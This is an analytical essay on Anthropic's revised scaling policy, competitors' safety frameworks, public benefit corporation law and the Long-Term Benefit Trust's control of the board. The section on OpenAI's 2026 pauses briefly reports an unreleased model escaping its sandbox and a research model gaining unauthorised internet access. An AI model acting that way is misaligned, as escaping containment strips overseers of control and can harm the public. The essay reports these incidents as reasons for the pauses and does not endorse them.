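Anthropic amended the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.1 clarified, after readers asked, that the new text did not prevent the company from pausing in other situations. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review and approve the choice of reviewers. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, which had covered models that could significantly help a threat actor. It now covers models that can stand in for one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could do the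 hardest work.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) revised the AI research threshold again. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress as a whole doubles in speed, probably because of automation. In the policy's example, improvements normally multiply a model's effective scale by 9 in a year, so doubling the speed would multiply it by 81, because two years' progress would take only one. The second test is not met if AI does a great deal of the research but other obstacles keep overall progress steady. Anthropic argues that such progress would probably continue at the same rate instead of accelerating out of control.

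The same version also requires Anthropic to disclose each passage it leaves out of a public Risk Report. But complete reports now go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. Staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal omissions. The amendments therefore improved outside scrutiny in some ways but reduced the number of employees who can see the full reports.

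Version 3.4, which was still in force on 2 December 2026, allows the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer to refuse to approve a model's development or release. The board and the trustees can block a decision that depends heavily on marginal risk, and Appendix A requires a delay in the two situations it describes. In all other cases, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. Anthropic also promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections, but Williams and Freund found it unclear whether the company would pause if it could not maintain them.

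Failure to meet the industry recommendations no longer stops anything by itself. In most cases, the company's leaders no longer promise to stop a release, though they still can, as they could before there was a policy.

### Why Anthropic gave up the pause

Anthropic said its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still unclear. By the time such a trial ends, more powerful models are available.

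Anthropic had also expected governments to help once models became dangerous, but the US government had shifted its focus to competition and growth. Some safeguards might be impossible without that help. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable governments was "currently not possible" and would probably need support from national security agencies. The company could have defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

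Anthropic's main argument for the rewrite was that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one paused and the others did not, those with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, told TIME that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training while competitors raced ahead. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, acknowledged that the biggest change was the move away from implied promises to pause even if others did not. He did not think sufficient regulation was likely.

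Another, less obvious reason for the change was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger costly safeguards or a pause. Removing those consequences might make the company's reports more honest.

These reasons support different remedies. If a threshold is ambiguous, a company can write a clearer one or, as Anthropic had been doing, assume when in doubt that a model has crossed it. If nobody can yet build the necessary safeguard, a company that promised not to proceed without it would normally have to wait. Only the argument about competitors supports going ahead anyway, and it depends on the belief that the industry is safer with Anthropic at the frontier.

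### Did the promise fail when it mattered?

Critics can point out that Anthropic kept the promise while it required little sacrifice and withdrew it just as its models approached the thresholds at which it might have required much more. The withdrawal came in the same week as the Pentagon's ultimatum over Anthropic's red lines. Rivals' unwillingness to pause was as foreseeable in 2023 as in 2026, and by 2026 Anthropic had already gained whatever trust and recruits the promise had brought it. A company with a time-inconsistency problem would have behaved the same way.

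Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, with one developer pausing while careless ones continued, "has not yet arisen". By that account, it abandoned the promise before it had to choose between keeping and breaking it. This was more honest than breaking the promise in secret, but it also meant that nobody learned whether Anthropic would have kept it.

The defence of the rewrite is that the old promise was already unreliable. Williams and Freund thought an actual pause was unlikely, partly because the footnote on competitors gave Anthropic a way out. In their view, Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep the promise but use the footnote to avoid pausing, or drop the promise and explain why. Using the footnote would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They preferred the last option, although their first reaction to the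 new policy had been negative.

They also accepted some of the criticism. They agreed that many people had understood the pause as binding and that Anthropic had not corrected them. Other companies had modelled their frameworks on the RSP and might now weaken them without publishing anything like the Risk Reports. Reporting a high risk will also never alarm governments as much as a leading company stopping work.

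Their three options leave out narrower promises. Anthropic could have kept an unconditional pause for a few clearly defined dangers and let an independent reviewer decide when it applied. It could also have made smaller promises that did not depend on rivals, such as the minimum staffing for safety goals that Williams and Freund suggested. Neither would have solved the problem of competition, but both would have limited the company more than a list of goals it can change.

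The old policy led Anthropic to develop better filters against chemical and biological weapons in order to meet ASL-3, at a cost the company considered "reasonable". OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. The evidence suggests that the conditional promise worked as long as Anthropic could afford the safeguard it required, but the company changed the promise when the safeguard might have been unaffordable.

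### What OpenAI and Google allow themselves

Anthropic's rivals also made their safeguards depend on those of other developers. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had really changed, and it would announce any adjustment, make sure the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind was vaguer in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It described its safeguards as recommendations for the industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

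As written, OpenAI's clause was the strictest of these. It applied only after a rival's release, whereas Anthropic's 2024 footnote also covered a rival that was about to pass a threshold. Google did not commit to taking any particular steps before relaxing its safeguards. But each company could judge its competitors without an outsider's agreement.

One company's use of such a clause can also trigger another's. Suppose a fourth company releases a dangerous model with weak filters. OpenAI may respond by relaxing its own filters, though not quite to the same level, and Google may then cite both companies when it relaxes its filters too. Every company would have followed its own policy, but the public would be less protected. A clause that let a company match only specific safeguards, for a limited time and with an outsider's consent, would reduce this risk.

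### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI had no pledge to pause as prominent as Anthropic's, but it stopped some of its most advanced training twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that an unreleased model had escaped from its sandbox, a closed testing environment. OpenAI also moved resources to safety work.

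The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered both training and evaluation of the most capable models. A research model had gained limited access to the internet. The Beijing newspaper 北京商报 (2026) reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* that OpenAI had abandoned the training run involved and planned to start a new one. ChatGPT and the service for software developers carried on as normal. When training resumed, the models no longer had live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, also describes a central system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

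During the second pause, OpenAI proposed something closer to a conditional promise. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power. But OpenAI called that standard "aspirational" and had not yet finished the framework for putting it into practice.

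A pause is better evidence than a promise, because it shows that a company was prepared to stop at least once. Even so, OpenAI's pauses are weak evidence that it puts safety above profit. They were short, they did not interrupt sales, and another escape could have been very bad for business. OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company stopped accepting new customers for its $200-a-month subscription in September. Pausing some training may therefore have been less of a sacrifice than usual.

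An expensive pause that nothing forced on a company is better evidence that the company is constrained than either a promise to pause or a pause after an accident. Some invented figures illustrate why. Suppose that after an escape, 95% of constrained firms would pause, but so would 60% of firms that treat safety as a product feature. Seeing a firm pause then multiplies the odds that it is constrained by only about 1.6. If 90% of constrained firms and 70% of feature firms would publish a promise to pause, the promise multiplies the odds by about 1.3. But if 60% of constrained firms and only 10% of feature firms would accept a long, expensive pause without any incident, seeing one multiplies the odds by six.

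A promise to pause may be weaker evidence of a company's motives than a surprise pause, but it has uses that a surprise pause lacks. Employees can point to it when managers want to hurry, and engineers know in advance which safeguards they must finish. A rival can make its own restraint conditional on a published promise, but not on a pause that begins without warning and may end the next day. The most convincing evidence of a company's motives would be keeping an earlier promise to pause even though doing so was very expensive, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has done that.

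### Slowing down together

By September 2026 the heads of both companies were talking about slowing down. Siddiqui reported that at a staff meeting Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised the possibility of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Democratic governments and the industry would then jointly govern the pace of development, and the United States would seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed only to the first step and has begun working with such evaluators. The other two steps need governments to act.

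Williams and Freund argued in March that a company blaming competition for its retreat should campaign harder for regulation. Amodei's essay partly addressed this criticism. In October Anthropic also added to its Roadmap a plan to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

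Other critics were not satisfied. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and of using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff, and concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". The signatories included Oliver Hart, the economist who argued with Zingales that stockholders care about more than money, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and people who want AI built as fast as possible. More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

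In its announcement, the Center cited the weakening of the RSP in February. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center also accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills and of presenting self-improving AI to investors as an advantage. The charge about the RSP is accurate, except that the statement says Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges. Anthropic announced the February rewrite and explained it at length, so "quietly" better describes the 2024 footnote. Most signatories have no commercial interest in the matter, but some do, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

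Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, addressed some of these concerns. He denied that the "race to the top" means hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. To encourage rivals to copy good practices, he tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. He admitted that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

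Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic is therefore running two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence, and drawing its rivals into both. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he thinks this is a bad trade, especially since a company can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees that this is possible but thinks it is less effective. Their disagreement depends on how much extra influence the leader has and how much its lead speeds up everyone else, and no one has measured either well.

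Amodei still considers stopping AI development altogether "infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes that companies can build it safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he wrote, "we would stop". This promise is also conditional, but it depends on what Anthropic believes, which outsiders can't test.

The delay to Anthropic's next model is better evidence of restraint than OpenAI's pauses in one respect, because according to Amodei no security incident or credible fear of one had prompted it. The company said it might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Nolan reported that it was also moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, on top of dozens already moved. But Anthropic had plenty of cash after its listing, and a six-week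 delay is short compared with the pause the old RSP might have required.

Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model in research, about a sixth to a quarter of the wait Amodei wants from the whole industry. The difference suggests how much more he thinks companies can do together than alone.

Anthropic had thus paused without having promised to, though it never took the pause it had promised earlier. Amodei hopes to formalise the new measures over time, but they are not yet part of the RSP. Until they are, Anthropic can end them without the board approval or published list of changes that amending the RSP requires.

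## What public benefit status requires of directors

Anthropic's board can rewrite the RSP, but it must comply with the company's charter. The charter makes Anthropic a public benefit corporation (PBC), whose stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". OpenAI's business has also been a PBC since October 2025. If PBC status required directors to turn down dangerous business, they could not remove that limit by changing a policy.

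### Three interests and no weights

Delaware has allowed public benefit corporations (PBCs) since 2013. They are for-profit companies, and ordinary corporate law applies to them except where sections 361 to 368 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter set different rules.

A PBC's charter must name at least one specific public benefit. This can be almost any good effect on people other than the stockholders, or a reduction in harm to them. Promoting opera can qualify, and so can making AI safer. The company can reword the stated benefit later. Anthropic's 2021 charter included the phrase "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", but the later versions that Willison (2026) examined, which run to 2024, have updated wording.

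Under section 365, directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter. The section does not rank or weight these three.

Public benefit status also protects directors. They owe no duty to the people affected or to anyone who hopes to gain from the public benefit. A balancing decision satisfies their fiduciary duties if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's shares does not in itself create a conflict. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director who has no conflict but fails to balance the interests has not acted disloyally or in bad faith. This matters because most charters excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but no charter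 can excuse disloyalty.

At least every two years, a PBC must report to its stockholders on how well it has promoted the public benefit. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress, and assesses whether the company has met them. The company does not have to publish the report or have an outsider check it unless the charter or bylaws require this.

Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. Anthropic's shares ended their first day at just over $97, and at that price $2 million buys about 20,600 shares, which many funds and some individuals could afford.

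### What an ordinary board may already refuse

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must try to maximise its long-term value for the stockholders. According to Greco and Guarnera's (2026) summary of the case law in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, they may consider other people's interests only as a means to that end.

In practice, directors have much more freedom than this suggests. Under the business judgment rule, courts rarely overrule informed directors who act in good faith and have nothing personal at stake. Suppose the board of an ordinary AI company turns down a $20 million contract for a use its safety policy forbids, even though its finance team estimates that accepting would cost only $15 million in lost trust. The directors can reply that a reputation for keeping promises will be worth more in ten years than anyone can now calculate. A stockholder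 who sued over the refusal would almost certainly lose.

The 2010 case of eBay v. Newmark shows where this freedom ends. Craigslist, a classified ads website, charged for very few of its ads. eBay bought 28.4% of the company in 2004, while Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster owned the rest and controlled it. After eBay launched a competing site, Newmark and Buckmaster adopted three measures to contain eBay. According to the law firm Potter Anderson's summary, *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, the Delaware Court of Chancery let them keep staggered terms for directors, which stopped eBay from electing a director on its own. But the court cancelled a share issue and a rights plan, which dilutes a stockholder whose stake grows too large.

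Newmark and Buckmaster had defended the rights plan as protecting craigslist's culture of public service. The court held that directors of a for-profit company cannot use such a plan to defend a strategy that "openly eschews stockholder wealth maximization" (quoted in Skadden's *The eBay Decision*, 2010). If the two men had been the only stockholders affected, the court wrote, "there would be no one to object" (quoted in Litigation & Trial's *eBay v. Newmark*, 2010).

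The ruling was about tactics against a minority stockholder and did not order craigslist to charge for more ads, but it still matters to an ordinary AI company with a red line. The board is safe if it argues that the red line protects the company's long-term value, but its legal position is weaker if it announces that it would keep the red line even if this made the stockholders permanently poorer.

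A PBC's directors can give that second reason openly. However, a hard constraint is in tension with their duty to balance, because section 365 requires them to consider the stockholders' financial interests, while the constraint forbids them to let revenue outweigh the limit. They could perhaps reconcile the two by weighing all three interests once, when they adopt the limit, and concluding that a rule without exceptions serves those interests best. Delaware's courts have not yet had to decide whether that would satisfy the duty.

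### A sale that the policy forbids

Public benefit status makes a safety limit binding only if the charter's purpose covers safety and the directors' duty to balance competing interests rules out a dangerous sale. Someone entitled to sue must also do so, and the court must be willing to overrule the board.

Imagine a listed AI company that is a PBC with the same stated purpose as Anthropic and a usage policy that forbids tracking people without their consent. A foreign government offers it a contract to build a profile of every resident from phone and payment records. The company expects to make $12 billion, after allowing for lost trust. The directors take legal advice, listen to safety staff who oppose the sale, and spend an afternoon discussing the three interests. They conclude that the profit would fund safety research and that a rival would otherwise take the contract. They vote five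 to two to amend the policy and sign the contract.

The purpose covers safety, since a company can hardly develop AI responsibly while ignoring the harm it does. But the ban on tracking was in the usage policy, not the charter, so the directors were free to amend it. They can also claim that the sale serves the purpose by paying for research. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Ortutay (2026) reports that Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, worries that people in Silicon Valley "really think that what they're doing is for the good of humanity". Directors who believe this may count almost any company growth as a public benefit.

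The duty to balance does not rule out the sale. Suppose the directors estimate the harm to residents at $20 billion and weigh each dollar of harm at λ times a dollar of profit, as in Hart and Zingales' model. They should refuse if 20λ is more than 12, that is, if λ is above 0.6. A board with a λ of 0.5 would accept and one with a λ of 1 would refuse, and both would have balanced the interests. The statute does not require directors to make such an estimate.

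Finding a plaintiff is difficult but not impossible. The residents cannot sue, because the directors owe them no duty. Most stockholders have little reason to sue, because they will share in the $12 billion. But a civil liberties group could buy $2 million of shares and sue. It would have to buy them before the board approved the sale, because a stockholder who sues on a company's behalf must normally have owned shares when the board made the decision.

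The group would probably still lose. To overcome the directors' protection, it would need facts suggesting that they were uninformed, had a conflict of interest, or approved something no sensible person would. The minutes show a long discussion, none of the directors has a stake in the customer, and a contract that earns the company $12 billion is hard to call senseless.

The first Delaware decision on PBC directors' duties makes such a suit look even less promising. MPower Financing, which lends to international students, ran short of cash in early 2025. Two of its lenders offered a rescue that would let them raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. A committee of independent directors accepted, and other stockholders sued, arguing that the committee had not searched hard enough for a better deal. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed the case, known as Drakes Landing, on 29 July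 2026. According to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026), the ruling suggests that boards which act rationally, on good information and without conflicts of interest "should have significant protection and flexibility".

Cook interpreted the test of "ordinary, sound judgment" as a ban on waste, meaning a deal so one-sided that no reasonable person would agree to it. He also held that stockholders who call a board uninformed must show that it was uninformed about all three interests. The MPower stockholders had complained only about money, and their complaint used the words "public benefit" once, as Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties* (2026) points out. The law firm thought Cook's reasoning might let directors win by showing that they had considered just one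 of the three interests.

No Delaware court has yet ruled on a suit by stockholders who wanted a board to pay more attention to the company's mission. Such stockholders would have a better chance if the directors had approved the surveillance contract in ten minutes without mentioning the residents, or if a director owned part of the company reselling the software. A court might then block the sale. But if the board's only fault was skipping the discussion, it could discuss the residents and approve the same contract again.

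A court can therefore require directors to consider the public, but is very unlikely to tell them how much weight to give it. Even this limited duty has some practical value. Morrison Foerster advises boards to record in their minutes how they weighed the three interests, and notes that companies generally have to produce those minutes when stockholders make a proper request for records. Directors may hesitate to approve a sale if the minutes will show that they expected it to harm thousands of people.

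A company that wanted a firmer limit could write one into its charter. The charter could state that failing to balance the interests counts as disloyalty, which section 365 allows, or require yearly public reports checked by an outsider. A flat charter ban on selling tools for mass surveillance would be a stronger limit, because directors could not weigh it against other interests. Changing it would take a stockholder vote.

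### Dropping the status

A company can also stop being a PBC. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) required the approval of two-thirds of the outstanding voting stock for this. Delaware repealed that requirement in 2020, so the change now follows the ordinary rule for amending a charter, which requires a board resolution and a majority of the outstanding votes unless the charter requires more.

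The 2020 amendments also gave directors more protection from lawsuits. By default, a failure to balance interests is no longer treated as disloyalty, a protection that previously applied only if the charter provided it. The legislature also extended the minimum stake stockholders need in order to sue to every kind of suit over balancing. Supporters of the changes wanted more companies to become PBCs. The old rules had discouraged this by requiring a vote as demanding as the vote to leave, and by letting stockholders who opposed the change make the company buy their shares at a price set by a court. The amendments made the status easier to adopt, but also easier to leave and therefore less durable.

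At Anthropic, the founders' 50.1% of the general vote would be enough for an ordinary majority. But they may not be able to drop public benefit status that easily, because changes to the company's governance need the agreement of several parties, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

A company can give up public benefit status quietly, as Elon Musk's xAI did. It began in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC, and had dropped the status by May 2024. At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI for putting profit ahead of its founding mission. Few people noticed the change until CNBC reported it in August 2025. It is hard to say whether the change affected xAI's products, because the company had already advertised a "rebellious streak" in its chatbot, Grok, in November 2023, when it was still a benefit corporation. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company,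 has since absorbed xAI, and its June 2026 prospectus presented Grok's "Unhinged" voice mode as giving users more "flexibility and control" (Gadinis, 2026).

Veeva Systems, which sells software to drug companies, listed its shares in 2013 as an ordinary company and became a PBC in 2021, the year after Delaware lowered the shareholder vote required to convert. Its stated purpose is to make the industries it serves more productive and to create good jobs. A software company can usually pursue both while making money, so Veeva's experience is little evidence of how directors behave when the public benefit is expensive.

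Nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs have listed their shares or plan to soon, according to Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*. They include the glasses seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade. Ortutay reported just before Anthropic's listing that all the PBCs already listed were much smaller than Anthropic.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus gives the public benefit duty as a reason for the company's "novel" structure. In an opening letter, the founders say the company held back its most capable model until it had satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors", though they do not say how much revenue.

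The prospectus also describes how the company's positions may harm it in future. The dispute with the Pentagon could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, Nolan reported. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that investors who dislike the company's choices may find it hard to replace its directors and managers.

Anthropic has also promised to keep advertising out of Claude. Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, contrasts this with xAI, which relies heavily on advertising and so gains from a less restrained chatbot that holds people's attention. Giving up advertising revenue may cost Anthropic little, because it sells mainly to banks, insurers and other businesses that pay for predictability.

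According to Ortutay, a public benefit fund will receive at least 5% of Anthropic's stock, and the founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. These gifts are large, but they don't limit how Anthropic earns its money, and a company could make the same gifts from the profits of a surveillance contract.

Warning investors that the company may put its mission first makes it harder for them to complain later that nobody told them. They might have a claim if the company's statements were misleading, but an accurate warning does not oblige the company to put its mission first. Google's 2004 prospectus prominently featured the motto "Don't Be Evil," which was not legally binding either.

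### What permission is worth

Defenders of the PBC can accept that it rarely forces directors to refuse anything, because they value it for permitting directors to refuse and for removing an excuse not to. When safety staff object to a profitable sale, an executive at an ordinary company can answer that the law requires the company to maximise profit. The business judgment rule makes this claim an exaggeration, but it may still end the discussion. At a PBC the claim is plainly false, so the executive has to defend the sale on its merits.

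The legal difference is largest when the company is for sale. Gadinis told Ortutay that Twitter's directors could not have rejected Musk's 2022 offer just because they thought he was the wrong person to police public debate, since he was offering far more than their advisers thought the company was worth. This probably understates an ordinary board's freedom to decide against selling. But once such a board decides to sell control, it has to seek the best price it can reasonably get. Cook held that a PBC's directors do not have this duty.

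Suppose two rivals bid for an AI company. One offers $300 billion and plans to scrap the company's red lines, while the other offers $270 billion and promises to keep them. The directors of an ordinary company would generally have to take the higher bid. A PBC's directors could take the lower one, after weighing the $30 billion its stockholders would lose against the interests of everyone else. Lawyers call this protection against unwanted buyers a "sweet pill". It would matter less at Anthropic while the founders can outvote other stockholders, but it could help preserve a safety policy at a company without such founders.

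Ortutay reports that stockholders tend to dislike the PBC form because it gives the board more power at their expense. That power also makes it harder to hold the directors to the mission. A board that sells the surveillance tool has as much legal protection as one that refuses, so whether the company sells it depends on who the directors are and who can remove them.

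## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Stockholders elect the directors of a listed company and can vote them out for turning down too much money. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees own no Anthropic shares, appoints most directors. If the board approved a dangerous sale, the trustees could replace those directors with people who would have refused it.

In September 2023, Anthropic explained why it had created the LTBT. Public benefit status alone would have left directors answerable only to stockholders, and directors often receive shares as part of their pay. Anthropic therefore created "a different kind of stockholder", one that votes but has no money at stake.

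### A trust without beneficiaries

In an ordinary trust, trustees look after property for particular people, who can sue if the trustees misuse it. Delaware also recognises purpose trusts, which serve a goal and have no such beneficiaries. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman describe how they designed one as Anthropic's outside lawyers. Its trustees must use their powers to make the company combine profit with its mission and the interests of the people it affects.

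Humanity can't sue, so the trust agreement lets Anthropic enforce the trust, as well as groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. Both may lose money when the trustees insist on caution, so they are more likely to sue the trustees for being too strict than for being too lenient.

The LTBT has five voting trustees. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and since then the trustees have elected their successors, as the boards of many nonprofit hospitals do. Each trustee serves a one-year term, so the others decide every year whether to keep them. The trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive before appointing a new trustee, but they do not need their approval.

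The trustees' power over the board comes entirely from Class T stock. The LTBT held 1,000 Class T shares until Anthropic merged them into one in September 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The single share carries the same power and has no expiry date.

At first the LTBT could elect one of five directors. That number was to grow to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic raised more money, and Anthropic promised the LTBT a majority within four years. One milestone in the charter was $6 billion of funding, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 analysis on the blog AI Lab Watch. Phasing in this power gave Anthropic time to fix mistakes in an untested structure. The company also guessed that a young business runs best with few people in charge and needs more checks once it affects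 more outsiders. The board now has seven seats, and the LTBT fills four of them.

### What the trustees can and cannot do

The trustees can elect and remove the four Class T directors. The board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, so the trustees could also have the chief executive replaced, but only if they found directors willing to do it.

Anthropic must also give the trustees advance notice of certain major steps. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the charter, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. Notice doesn't let the trustees veto a step, but it gives them time to persuade or replace the directors.

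The trustees' only direct veto comes from the RSP and covers Risk Reports that rely mainly on the argument from marginal risk. They can also request an outside review of a report.

The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They can't cancel a contract or put a deleted sentence back into the usage policy. They advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, but the leaders may ignore the advice. In 2023 Anthropic expected the trustees to stay out of ordinary business and concentrate on extreme events. For example, they could make sure that Anthropic's leaders have a reason to test models for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to market.

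The trustees need to know what happens inside the company. They may request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the LTBT's purpose. Anthropic may refuse in order to protect confidential customer information, or if meeting a request would cost far more than it is worth. The exception for customer information could be a serious gap, because a dispute over a red line usually concerns what a particular customer wants to do.

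### Five classes of shares

The LTBT kept its majority of the board after the November 2026 listing, but the listing changed who controls the other seats. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 and they opened at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). Buyers got very little say in how the company is run. Anthropic's October registration statement sets out five classes of common stock.

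| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, together at most 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The LTBT | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, including elections for the other directors | No |
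| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The seven co-founders behind the Class F share are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company left out Mann, an eighth person whom it still calls a co-founder. Each of the seven owns about 240 million Class A shares, and their combined holdings make up roughly a tenth of the company. They could give away 98% of those shares and keep their 50.1% of the vote, which issuing new shares does not dilute.

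Any four of the seven founders can decide how the Class F share votes. If no majority agrees, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears once the number of the seven in the founders' company has stayed below three for 90 days. Dario Amodei also has some votes of his own. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) found that two charities have irrevocably given him the votes of their shares.

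Before the listing, common stockholders elected the Amodeis to the board, and investors elected Yasmin Razavi through the preferred shares they had received for funding the company. Now the founders' votes decide all three seats that the LTBT does not fill.

Founder control is common among technology companies. Of the 31 that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares, according to figures Lichtenberg cited. Anthropic is unusual because people with no stake in the company choose most of its board.

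Because the LTBT controls the board, Anthropic also counts as a "controlled company" and is exempt from some of Nasdaq's rules, including the requirement that an independent committee nominate directors. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chair of its board, on its nominating committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. Once the Class F share is gone, the board will divide into three groups serving three-year terms, with one group elected each year. Someone who bought most of the shares would then need at least two annual elections to replace most of the stockholder-elected directors. If the Class T share passed to someone who did not support Anthropic's mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on its public benefit purpose.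 That is a weak safeguard because public benefit law leaves directors so much freedom.

Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund that it owns entirely and that is separate from the LTBT. The fund may make donations or pay people harmed by AI. Its 846.8 million Class N shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026).

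### Who can overrule the trustees

Anthropic wanted a trust that would be hard to abolish in a crisis but possible to repair if the design turned out badly. Morley and colleagues describe three ways to change it:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
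- A large enough supermajority of stockholders could impose a change without the trustees' consent.

The supermajority of stockholders needed to change the trust without the trustees' consent was to rise as the LTBT gained power. Anthropic called this provision a "failsafe" but did not say how large the supermajority had to be. A trust that 55% of the votes could abolish would offer little protection against investors, while one that took 95% to abolish would be nearly permanent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, another AI Lab Watch post, argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked.

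The older charter did include some thresholds. One option required approval from half of the Series A shares, from an early funding round, and three-quarters of the other voting preferred shares. The other required 85% of all general votes, excluding the trust's own. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* said it would be odd and misleading if this were the failsafe Anthropic had described, and suggested that the real one might be in the trust agreement.

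That suggestion was probably right. According to loops, the September 2026 charter allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary shares only with the consent of the LTBT and a supermajority of several share classes. It gave other stockholders no way to override the trust. Delaware law also generally gives a class of shares its own vote on any charter amendment that would weaken its special rights, so the founders can't use their 50.1% alone to delete the trustees' powers. Anyone trying to get around the trustees would therefore have to use the trust agreement or another contract that binds the LTBT.

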